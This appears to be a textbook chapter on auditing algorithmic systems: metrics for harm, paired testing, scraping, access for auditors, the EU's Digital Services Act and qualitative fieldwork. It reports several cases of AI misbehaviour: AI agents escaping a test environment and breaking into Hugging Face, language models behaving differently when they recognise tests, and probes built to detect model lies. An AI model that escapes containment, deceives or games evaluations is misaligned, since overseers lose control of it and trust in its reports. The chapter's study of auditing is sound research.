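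The interviews can't show how common these problems are. The researchers sent cold emails to 73 practitioners and got one interview, so most participants came through other routes, such as professional contacts. People with complaints were probably more willing to talk. The interviewers also asked about validity and six other qualities by name, so it is less surprising that everyone commented on validity. The interviews are more useful for their detail about what went wrong. They also suggest that a better definition would solve only part of the problem, since it wouldn't help with licences or lack of time.

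### Averages and worst cases

Even when the score for each answer is valid, evaluators still have to decide how to summarise thousands of scores. Suppose one model scores 1 for harm on each of 100 prompts, while another scores 0 on 95 and 20 on the other five. Both average 1, but a hospital or school would have good reason to worry more about the second.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, treat harm as a distribution for this reason. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models, and three language models graded every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. Each grade runs from 0 to 1. If the four grades are b, f, e and k, the method combines them into a harm score H and then a "log-risk" L:

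H = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − f)(1 − e)(1 − k)

L = −ln(1 − H)

An answer that scores 0.8 on all four has an H of 0.998, and one that scores 0.9 on all four has an H of 0.9999. Their values of L are 6.4 and 9.2, so the logarithm separates very bad answers that H barely distinguishes. The main statistic, CVaR95, is the average L of the worst 5% of answers, or about 45 of the 901.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest CVaR95, at 1.7, and Llama 3.1 405B the highest, at 8.4. Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages conceal large differences in worst-case behaviour, but their results for these 11 models support this only weakly. Ranking the models by average L gives the same order as ranking by CVaR95, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are close on both measures, swap places. The worst cases are still worth reporting, because a buyer may want to reject any model above some limit.

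The grades are less certain than the mathematics. Two of the three graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models under test. The graders didn't know which model had written an answer, and the ranking stayed stable when the researchers varied the panel, but nobody compared the grades with human judgements. A model can also score well by refusing to answer. The worst 5% of a researcher's prompts also doesn't represent the worst-treated 5% of the public. In Thorpe, the worst outcomes that mattered were those of the 350 honest households that lost their benefits, and finding these households would have required data about people.

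### Is the extra work worth it?

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they have heard in conversation. One is that current evaluations are flawed but work well enough. Another is that developers already check their instruments against labelled data, meaning examples with known answers. Wallach and colleagues reply that such checks test only one narrow kind of validity. The health-care software supports their point. Its labels were medical costs, which it predicted well for both groups, so more testing against those labels would have made the hospital more confident in a biased score.

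Wallach and colleagues answer the objection that evaluating AI isn't social science by arguing that many of the relevant concepts are bound up with people and society. Their argument is convincing for demeaning text but less so for simpler things, such as whether a system generates phone numbers. Anyone can observe that directly, and one practitioner whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had no trouble measuring it.

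Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the framework takes time. Wallach and colleagues argue that writing down assumptions should take little effort for people who say they already think about them. They consider consulting social scientists optional for those without the time or budget, though wise when the stakes are high. They agree that getting the field to adopt the framework would be a lot of work. A team may have to pay experts, train annotators and protect them from distressing material, and then check validity again whenever it uses the instrument somewhere new. There is no rule for when a measurement is valid enough, so a company could stop too early or keep checking indefinitely.

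Wallach and colleagues support their position with examples but do not compare teams that use the framework with teams that don't. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores with medical records, and Jacobs and Wallach applied most of the seven checks only afterwards. Following the checks would have led a hospital to make that comparison, but the hospital would still have needed the records and a reason to look. In the 2024 version of their paper, Wallach and colleagues warn that better measurement does not automatically lead to better policy.

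Johnson proposes a larger change, in which evaluators describe the range of a model's responses instead of giving a single verdict. In Johnson's view, a benchmark helps create what it appears to record. Johnson's benchmark compares the distribution of a model's answers with survey answers from people in different countries. It asks each question in several wordings, because a model may respond differently when asked how "important" religion is than when asked how "unimportant" it is. This approach suits questions about values, on which people legitimately disagree. It is less useful to a hospital with a limited number of nurses, which has to rank its patients and needs to know whether the ranking reflects how ill they are.

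## How is a deployed system audited?

The researchers who found the bias in the hospital software had access to its scores and the patients' medical records. Most auditors of deployed systems have access to much less. What they can find out depends on their relationship with the operator, the technique they use, and how much the operator or the law allows them to see.

### Auditors and the stages of an audit

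Birhane and colleagues call auditors internal if they have a contract with the organisation they are auditing, and external if they don't. An accountancy firm that a platform hires to check its compliance is therefore an internal auditor, even where the law calls it independent. This is the case under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to undergo an audit every year. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, count only a company's own staff as internal auditors, so they would call the same firm external.

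Under either definition, it matters who pays for the audit. When an auditing firm works under contract, the client usually chooses the firm and pays its fee. Auditors without a contract choose their own targets, but have little protection if a company they audit retaliates.

Birhane and colleagues describe four stages of an audit, though some audits skip one or more. Suppose a tenants' association investigates Thorpe's benefits office. The first stage is discovering the harm. Several agency cleaners report that the office has stopped their payments, so the association decides to examine the fraud score and the rule that stops payments when the score is above 80.

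The association then chooses a standard for judging the office. A standard can be a broad principle, such as fairness, or a precise threshold. Auditors of American hiring tools, for example, often check whether each group's selection rate is at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. The association's standard is that honest people with irregular wages should lose their payments no more often than other honest people.

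Next, it compares the system's performance with that standard. About 2,000 of Thorpe's 10,000 claimants have irregular wages, and 210 of them (10.5%) wrongly lose their payments. So do 140 of the other 8,000 (1.75%). The office has failed to meet the standard.

Finally, the association communicates the results to people who might act on them, such as the office, an ombudsman or a newspaper. The form of the report matters. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls the platforms' risk assessments and audits "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Its publisher, Tech Policy Press, built a searchable library of the documents so that people could ask an AI assistant about them.

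Auditors can examine a system before launch, during a limited release or once it is in wide use. Verma and colleagues warn that problems found after launch can take a long time to fix, and that the harm may spread in the meantime.

### Testing a system from outside

Auditors can run paired tests on software, as they do on landlords, by submitting two applications or adverts that differ in one respect. In 2021 the computer scientists Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann used this method to test how Facebook and LinkedIn decide who sees job adverts. They bought adverts for pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but have different workforces. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and for Instacart, where more are women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advert than for the Instacart advert. The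 team found no such skew on LinkedIn.

A paired test can show that one difference between two cases changed the outcome. Here, it showed that differences in qualifications did not explain Facebook's choices. The test doesn't show how the system made those choices or how many people missed a job because of them. Paired tests also can't be used in some settings. For example, an auditor can't test the fraud detection model in Thorpe's office by submitting pairs of invented claims, because that would be fraud.

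Auditors can test more conditions by writing software that imitates users. In 2015 Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta published an experiment that used about 1,000 simulated users, each starting with a fresh browser, to test Google's adverts. The software randomly set the gender in Google's advert settings to male for half of the users and female for the other half, and sent them all to the same job websites. It then collected the adverts that each user saw on a news site. Adverts for a coaching service that promised jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times for the male group and 318 times for the female group.

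Random assignment makes it very likely that the gender setting caused the difference. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the advertiser had asked to target men, whether Google's software had learned to show the ad to men more often, or whether other advertisers had bid more to reach women. Scripted accounts also lack the years of searches, purchases and friendships that shape what a real person sees.

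Scraping, or using software to copy what a website displays, lets auditors observe a system's effects without posing as particular users. Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson used it to study automated pricing on Amazon in 2016. For four months, they recorded every merchant's prices for 1,641 popular products. They looked for merchants whose prices closely followed another price, such as the lowest competing offer, and identified more than 500 who were probably using pricing algorithms.

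Scraping can cover a whole market and track changes over time, but it can't capture private pages or what a website shows a particular person. Scraped pages also don't show how prices are set, so Chen and colleagues had to infer from price changes that an algorithm was setting a merchant's prices. Many websites forbid scraping in their terms of use, so auditors may face legal threats or lose access.

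Auditors can find out what real people see by asking them to donate data. In 2021 the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for a healthier internet, reported on a browser extension that let people flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. More than 37,000 people took part and sent in 3,362 reports. YouTube had recommended 71% of the flagged videos.

That figure means little on its own, because YouTube's recommendations account for a large part of all viewing. Mozilla's comparison with searches is more useful. Volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. Donated data reflects real histories and habits, but volunteers for a project about bad videos are unlikely to be typical viewers. They also decided for themselves what counted as a regret. The method also depends on the platform tolerating it. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts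 of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts from volunteers' browsers.

### Looking inside

An auditor who has the model itself can change one input at a time and see how the score changes. In 2023, Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* published an investigation of a model that Rotterdam had used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The journalists had obtained the model and its training data, which outsiders rarely manage to do. They ran profiles through the model, which used 315 inputs, and found that it gave higher scores to women, parents and people who struggled with Dutch.

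Inspecting a model in this way can reveal a pattern before anyone complains about it. It can't show what caseworkers do with a score, so it would not distinguish Thorpe from Marley. When a company refuses access, auditors sometimes examine a substitute. Birhane and colleagues mention an audit of Proctorio's exam-monitoring software that tested the open-source software it was built on. The results would apply to Proctorio's product only to the extent that the company had left the open-source software unchanged.

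Auditors can use an operator's records to find out what happened to people. For ProPublica's 2016 audit of COMPAS, which Verma and colleagues cite as an early case, journalists obtained scores for 18,610 people through a public-records request to the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. They matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, then checked who had been arrested again within two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested in that time, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

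The journalists did this without seeing the formula, but they could not learn from the records why the scores differed. Records also contain the operator's mistakes and omissions, such as the unchallenged stops that Thorpe logs as confirmed fraud. Some companies share their records voluntarily, and researchers have studied hiring using records from pymetrics, which assesses job applicants.

### How much access does an auditor need?

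Auditors usually ask for more access to the model, and companies resist to protect trade secrets and personal data. Even after a serious incident, auditors may get only limited access. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

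Goyal and colleagues argue that the debate neglects two other resources, data and computing power, and that one resource can sometimes replace another. They test this by training a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They vary three things together:

- Access is how much of the model's working the probe can see. At the lowest level it sees only the final answer. It may then see the raw score behind the answer, and after that the values in the model's hidden layers, which are the successive steps of its calculation.
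- Data is the number of queries that the auditor can put to the model.
- Compute is the size of the probe, measured by how many adjustable numbers it contains.

They train a probe for every combination of resources and record how well it does. They can then draw level curves, which join combinations that give equally good audits, just as contour lines on a map join places at the same height. The figures below are invented and show the average error, in percentage points, when an auditor estimates how much more often a model approves one group than another.

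| What the auditor sees | 10 queries | 50 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Final answers and hidden layers | 9 | 5 | 4 |

An auditor can reach an error of 5 points with 100 queries and no access to the hidden layers, or with 50 queries and access to them. A company that wants to keep its model's workings private could therefore offer 50 more queries instead. Access to the hidden layers would not help this audit if the error were the same with and without it at every number of queries.

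Goyal and colleagues applied the method to three tasks. In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2 |

In one study, researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, with gaps of many sizes, and set some aside to test the probes. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. With moderately large probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

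This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the auditor can already see the outputs. The main problem is having too few of them. If a model approves about half of each group and the auditor simply compares the approval rates of n people from each, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.5 / n)

The uncertainty is 0.10 with 50 people in each group and 0.05 with 200, so halving it takes four times as many queries. But an auditor who subtracts one rate from the other needs very little computing power. The benefit of a larger probe in this task may therefore come in good part from using a neural network as the auditor.

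In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The probe had to pick out these false answers. Goyal and colleagues measured the probability that it would rate a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. They again used small classifiers, 1,500 in all.

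Probes that saw only the final answers scored about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries, because a plain yes or no doesn't show which input produced it. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. More queries per model helped up to about 100, but larger probes rarely helped.

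The amount of access needed also depended on how the developer cheated. In the main experiment, the developer substituted an input for which the model was about as confident. In an earlier version, the developer chose the nearest input with the opposite answer. Those inputs tended to lie close to the model's dividing line between yes and no, so their raw scores were close to zero, and a probe with access to the raw scores detected the cheating almost every time. A real auditor wouldn't know in advance how carefully the company had hidden its cheating.

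The third task tested whether the probe could detect lies by four open language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. The probe was trained on examples in which researchers had instructed each model to deceive a user about simple facts. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the detection score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With no hidden layers, the average score was 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts. With one hidden layer, it was 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. On average, more data did not fully make up for a lack of access, though it did for one model, Mistral.

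These probes did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On lies in which a model gave a different answer under pressure, the probes for two of the four models did no better than chance, and extra access sometimes made the results worse. The probes had probably learned features of the instructed lies, perhaps including traces of the instruction. An auditor with complete access could still miss deception in an unfamiliar form.

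The results are most useful as a reason not to set one access rule for every audit. A regulator checking whether a lender treats two groups differently should probably ask for many of the lender's decisions before the model's internals. If the regulator suspects that the lender is faking its answers, access to the internals becomes much more important.

The exact figures may not carry over to real audits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and the third used lies from a benchmark. A trained probe is also a poor substitute for a human auditor, who can read documents, interview staff and follow up a surprising answer. Goyal and colleagues note that a better method might achieve more with the same resources, but their level curves show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look somewhat better than a typical attempt.

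### When researchers have a legal right to data

For years, researchers studying online platforms relied on tools that the companies offered voluntarily. This access has shrunk, as Boutopoulou (2026) describes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research tool in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers used to follow public posts. Boutopoulou argues that without better access, nobody in the UK can independently check whether new protections for children online are working.

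The Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route in the EU. It covers platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish media regulator, sets out two ways to get data:

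| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Example | An archive of public posts | Records that only the platform holds |
| Who receives the application | The platform | A national regulator, which vets the researcher |

To access non-public data, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also keep the data secure, request no more than they need and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include those involving illegal content, elections, fundamental rights and the protection of children.

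Requests for platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act had produced little by September 2026, when Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, gave a talk on them. According to notes by Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, regulators had not yet approved any request for non-public data. They were examining applications over several rounds, and researchers had to apply separately for each platform. The Irish regulator handled most of the work because most of the platforms have their EU base in Ireland. Applicants also had to guess what records a platform might hold, because platforms publish only superficial catalogues. Public data was easier to request, but platforms disagreed about what counted as public. Weller advised researchers to combine legal requests with scraping and donated data.

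The Commission has begun to enforce the rules. It fined X €120 million in late 2025, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X agreed to screen researchers faster, give them public data free of charge and stop using its terms to forbid eligible researchers from scraping. X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an outside audit of them. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient because of weaknesses in its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

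On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, and ChatGPT has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that audits and data access will apply to ChatGPT's search function. The search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but people also use ChatGPT for other things, so it is unclear how much researchers will be able to learn about conversations that involve no search, such as those in which people seek emotional support.

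Many deployed systems fall outside these rules. The Act would not help researchers study Thorpe's fraud model, because a town's benefits office is not a large online platform. They would have to rely on freedom-of-information law, as journalists often do, and the software company might object that its formula is a trade secret.

### When auditors see a better system than the public

An operator that knows it is being audited can behave better than usual during the audit. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and turn the pollution controls fully on, then reduce them on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the deception by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. A company could similarly recognise an auditor's account and route the auditor's questions to a more careful model. Language models can also behave differently when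 they recognise a test, even if nobody at the company intends it.

Misleading evidence may also result from a mistake. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given to researchers left out about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the data did not match a report Facebook had published. Facebook called the omission an error.

Both cases came to light because someone compared the official evidence with evidence from another source, which is a good reason to keep several kinds of auditor. Goyal and colleagues contrast the few evaluators who work inside companies and have extensive access with the larger number of outsiders, who are more independent but see less. The outsiders can check whether the public gets the same system the insiders examined.

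Thorpe's auditor could do this by asking a random sample of claimants to request their own fraud scores from the office. The auditor would then run the same claims through the copy of the model that the company had supplied, and look for scores that differed. Suppose the copy gives a different score for 5% of all claims. The chance that a sample of 50 claims includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

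With 100 claims, the chance rises above 99%. The check works only if the office gives claimants the scores it really used and the company can't tell which claimants will ask.

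## What do interviews and fieldwork find that numbers miss?

An auditor could not learn from Thorpe's records why 200 honest households never won back their housing support. Somebody has to interview the families to find out, because a missing document would need a different remedy from a confusing letter.

In qualitative research, social scientists interview people, watch them work and read documents to find out how a system produces its effects.

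### From a conversation to a finding

Qualitative researchers usually choose people who see the system from different positions, rather than at random. In Thorpe, these would include claimants who appealed, claimants who gave up, the two caseworkers and whoever set the threshold at 80. This helps researchers avoid treating one group's account as complete. People who distrust officials may ignore a stranger's letter, so researchers also ask participants to introduce them to others, a method called snowball sampling. It reaches people who aren't on any list, but the sample can be less varied because friends often have similar experiences.

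Most interviews are semi-structured, meaning the researcher brings some questions but also follows up on whatever the person mentions. This helps the researcher learn about problems they didn't expect. If a questionnaire only covered whether Thorpe's letter was clear, the researcher might never learn that some people were too frightened to open it.

People can't tell an interviewer about things they haven't noticed. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a study of an American child-welfare agency, found that caseworkers recognised the automated parts of their tools only when the researchers explicitly asked them to think in those terms. Observation helps researchers see what people overlook and where their actions differ from what they say. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), researchers sat in on an agency's meetings and noted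 when staff praised an algorithm or complained that someone had misused it. They then raised those moments in 20 interviews. Internal documents are a further check, because an email from the time may contradict a manager's memory.

Researchers then code the material, which means attaching short labels to passages. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) transcribed 10.5 hours of workshops, created more than 1,000 codes and grouped similar ones into themes, such as "labels and stigmatization". Coding everything makes it harder to quote only the passages that suit an argument.

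A second researcher can check the coding by labelling the same passages independently. Suppose two people read 100 passages and each applies the label "fear of blame" to 20 of them. They agree on 84 passages, which sounds good, but they would agree on about 68 by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68). A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

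A kappa of 0.5 suggests that the label's definition is too vague. Some qualitative researchers don't calculate kappa because they see coding as interpretation, on which careful readers can differ. They may instead look for cases that contradict a theme, or ask participants whether the findings seem right.

### Scores that officials work around

The sociologist Angèle Christin observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, then studied three criminal courts in the United States and one in France. Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) reports that newsroom managers had ordered software for every employee's computer to track each article's readership, but some writers avoided it on principle. Many judges and prosecutors likewise didn't use the risk scores that their courts had introduced, which a survey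 of courts' software purchases would have missed. *Algorithms in practice* (2017), Christin's paper, calls this gap between intended and actual effects "decoupling".

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of four large American criminal courts, also reports that qualitative research consistently finds that some court officials use the scores more than others. But professionals don't always resist such numbers. In *Clickbait Crime News?*, Ben-Menachem (2026) interviewed 58 crime journalists in 40 American newsrooms to examine a case in which audience figures supported what journalists already did.

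*Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) studies the pretrial officers who calculate defendants' risk scores before a judge sees them. Riley interviewed 74 people, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers and attend bail hearings. Virginia's tool assigns points to facts about a defendant, then combines the resulting risk level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention. Officers can override the recommendation if they give a written reason, but state guidelines limit overrides to 15% of cases.

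Anyone with the state's database could count those overrides. Riley found that officers also influenced the outcome in ways that wouldn't appear in the count. One officer described changing the entries for employment and drug use when a defendant was close to the cutoff, to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping the changed entries. Others left the recommendation alone but wrote notes to the court about the defendant's circumstances, which didn't count towards the 15%.

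Even the recorded facts depended on who recorded them. One officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 and excluded odd jobs. Some defendants had no score, and pretrial officers suspected that jail staff had avoided arranging interviews by falsely reporting that these defendants had refused them. A judge might then take the missing score as a sign that the defendant was uncooperative.

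A statistical audit of the Virginia tool would treat employment as a fact about the defendant and the override rate as a measure of human discretion. Riley's evidence undermines both assumptions, although it can't show how often officers alter a score. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2021) concludes from fieldwork in a police department and a criminal court that prediction tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone to account.

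### How a police stop raises a risk score

*Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne, 2017) draws on two and a half years of fieldwork at the Los Angeles Police Department. Brayne interviewed and observed 75 people, rode in patrol cars and a helicopter, and read training manuals. Some divisions adopted new software during the fieldwork, so Brayne could watch the work change and compare those divisions with ones that had not yet adopted it.

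One police division gave people points to identify "chronic offenders". A person received five points each for a violent criminal history, a known gang affiliation, a prior arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Every contact with the police added one point. Officers looked for people with high scores and stopped them, sometimes for jaywalking or failing to signal, and each stop raised the score again.

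Five such stops therefore counted as much as an arrest with a handgun. If someone checked, the scores would predict later police contacts well, but partly because they had caused those contacts. Brayne learned how this feedback loop worked by asking officers why they stopped people. The department ended the programme in 2019.

While riding along, Brayne also saw where other police data came from. The department sent officers maps of areas where software predicted crime, and officers reported how many minutes they spent there. Brayne was surprised to see an officer type in the car's location by hand. The cars had automatic trackers, but the department had left them switched off because the officers' union objected. An analyst testing whether patrols in the predicted areas reduced crime would have had to rely on the officers' own figures.

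### What families know about child-welfare software

Some American child-welfare agencies use predictive models to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including families, agency staff and service providers, and found that much of the participants' discomfort with algorithms came from distrust of the existing child-welfare system. A more accurate model would not remove that distrust.

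How people react to an offer of help also depends on what the agency tells them. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020), a talk about this research, reports that participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But when the offer mentioned that mothers like them had a one-in-five chance of losing their child to the authorities, participants took it as a threat. They wholly opposed mentioning a statistical tool in this context.

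Stapleton and colleagues held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents whom agencies had investigated and people who worked in child welfare. Two were for parents only, so that nobody had to speak in front of a caseworker. Of the 32 participants who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, eight were neutral and five agreed. Many participants came through the researchers' contacts or an organisation that trains parents as advocates, so they are not a representative sample of American parents.

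Several participants wanted agencies to use models to direct money, childcare or housing to families. Others warned that parents already avoid asking for help because a teacher or social worker may report them. If a model also counts the use of public services as a sign of risk, parents have another reason to avoid those services. A family that never asks for help leaves no record, so this harm would not appear in the model's error rate.

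Participants also disputed what the data measured. The head of a private child-welfare agency, who had grown up in foster care, argued that six past cases meant the system had failed to help a family six times. In the models, the same history counts as evidence about the parents. Several participants suggested using the data to evaluate agencies instead.

### The people who do AI's manual work

Studies of a system's users can leave out the workers who label its training data or remove violent posts from the platforms it runs on. Many work for outsourcing companies and have signed agreements not to discuss their jobs. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues worked with moderators in Kenya and Nigeria who had never received copies of documents such as their employment contracts and confidentiality agreements.

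The team used the EU's data-protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The researchers argue that this right extends to workers in Africa if their employer transfers personal data to or from the EU. They obtained documents from the companies in four cases, and found that the contracts did not tell moderators what their work would involve. Four cases can't show what is typical of the industry, but it is harder for a company to dispute its own contract than a worker's account.

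The legal right also makes researchers less dependent on a company's goodwill. Fairwork, a research project that rates working conditions, had earlier examined contracts at Sama, an outsourcing company, with Sama's cooperation. Sama at first met none of the project's standards, then made 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023. Its score fell to 3 in the next assessment.

### Watching civil servants use Copilot

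Field studies of generative AI often combine interviews with measurement. In late 2024 the UK's Department for Business and Trade gave its staff 1,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Excel. For the department's evaluation, published in August 2025, researchers surveyed and interviewed staff and observed them at work.

In the survey, 72% of users were satisfied. In the observed sessions, Copilot helped people summarise reports and write emails faster, but those who used it to analyse data in Excel were slower and did worse work. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the tool had made the department more productive. In interviews, some neurodivergent staff described how much it helped them with writing, a benefit that an average time saving would hide. Models have improved a lot since then, so the results for particular tasks are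 out of date, but the gap between satisfaction and performance is still a good reason not to rely on a survey alone.

### Robodebt

In Australia, testimony and an official inquiry exposed harm that the government had counted as success in its own measures. Robodebt, an automated system that began as a pilot in 2015, was meant to find people who had been paid too much in benefits. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning.

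Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals. The system divided the total by 26, as if the person had earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job, claimed benefits for the second half and correctly reported no income. The system would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight and count A$13,000 as unreported income. A student who couldn't produce old payslips would receive a debt notice.

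The government counted the debts as savings in its budget. Those figures did not distinguish people who repaid false debts from people who had really been overpaid. From early 2017 people published their own accounts through the #NotMyDebt campaign, and lawyers brought test cases. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. In 2021 the judge who approved a class action settlement put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

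A royal commission, an inquiry with the power to compel evidence, heard from more than 100 witnesses and reported in July 2023. Two mothers described how their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, testified that she had warned senior officials in 2017 that the debts were wrong. Internal documents showed that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. The commission reported that the scheme had saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million.

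Administrative records provided the number of debts, but only after a court challenge had established that the debts were unlawful. Witnesses described how the notices affected people and what officials had known. Their testimony couldn't establish how many people became ill or died because of the scheme, and nobody has a reliable figure.

### What can 30 interviews prove?

Critics object that qualitative studies are too small to show how common a problem is. Suppose that one in ten of Thorpe's wrongly stopped households couldn't read the letter. If a researcher interviewed 30 of these households at random, the chance of meeting at least one with this problem would be:

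1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

The study would very probably find the problem. But if three of the 30 households mentioned it, the 95% confidence interval for its frequency would run from about 2% to 27%. Thirty interviews can therefore reveal a problem but are far too few to measure how common it is. Real samples are seldom random, so even this wide range would understate the uncertainty.

Researchers can use interviews to write better questions for a follow-up survey. If someone had surveyed Virginia's pretrial officers about overrides before Riley's fieldwork, the officers might have reported only the formal ones. A better survey would also include a question about whether they had ever changed an entry to see if the recommendation changed.

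Interviews and fieldwork can support some conclusions without measuring how often something happens. If even one officer changes the inputs, the override log is incomplete. Brayne's description of the points system shows how police attention could lead to more police attention, even if other cities use different rules. Brayne chose Los Angeles because its police were unusually advanced in their use of data, so it may not be typical.

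The researcher's presence can also change what people say. Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that a white man ran all their workshops, while most participants were Black or Latina women. One participant suspected that the software's inventors were behind the study and wanted to learn how to answer their critics. The team tried not to judge what people said, and surveys before and after the workshops showed no significant change in opinions. This is some evidence that the researchers didn't persuade anyone, but it doesn't show that everyone spoke freely. Long fieldwork helps more, because police officers will find it hard to keep changing their behaviour for an observer over two and a half years.

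### Taking part without having a say

In participatory research, people affected by a system help choose the questions, gather the evidence and interpret it. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which 25 data workers from Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and other countries investigated their own workplaces. They produced 21 works, including comics, podcasts and documentaries, on subjects such as unpaid wages and the psychological toll of the job. The workers own what they made and chose whether to remain anonymous.

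According to its website, Data Workers' Inquiry, the project pays these researchers for all their hours over two to four months. It recruits only people who already belong to a union, works council or similar group. Miceli and colleagues say this is partly for safety, because experienced organisers know more about the risks of speaking out. As a result, the project collects few accounts from workers who are isolated or fairly content. The African moderators' study went further in sharing credit, because five of its seven authors belong to the moderators' union.

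Participation can also waste people's time. Data & Society (2024) warns that researchers may ask for unpaid work, approach the same civil rights groups repeatedly, or treat a few people as representatives of a whole community. Critics call consultation that serves mainly as publicity "participation washing". In one workshop run by Stapleton and colleagues, a parent asked the lead author whether the study would help families or only an academic career.

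The two child-welfare studies show how hard it is to let people choose what to discuss and also give them real influence. Brown and colleagues worked with an agency that was developing a model, and asked participants about particular design choices. Stapleton and colleagues worked independently, so they could ask whether agencies should use such models at all, but they could not make an agency listen to the answer.

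Some auditors now examine participation itself. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) proposes an interview-based audit for AI projects that claim to serve the public. Among other things, the audit considers whether affected people can meaningfully influence a project's design and governance. It is useful to ask any organisation what it changed because of what people told it, since Thorpe, for example, could meet claimants every month for a year and still stop payments whenever a score passed 80.

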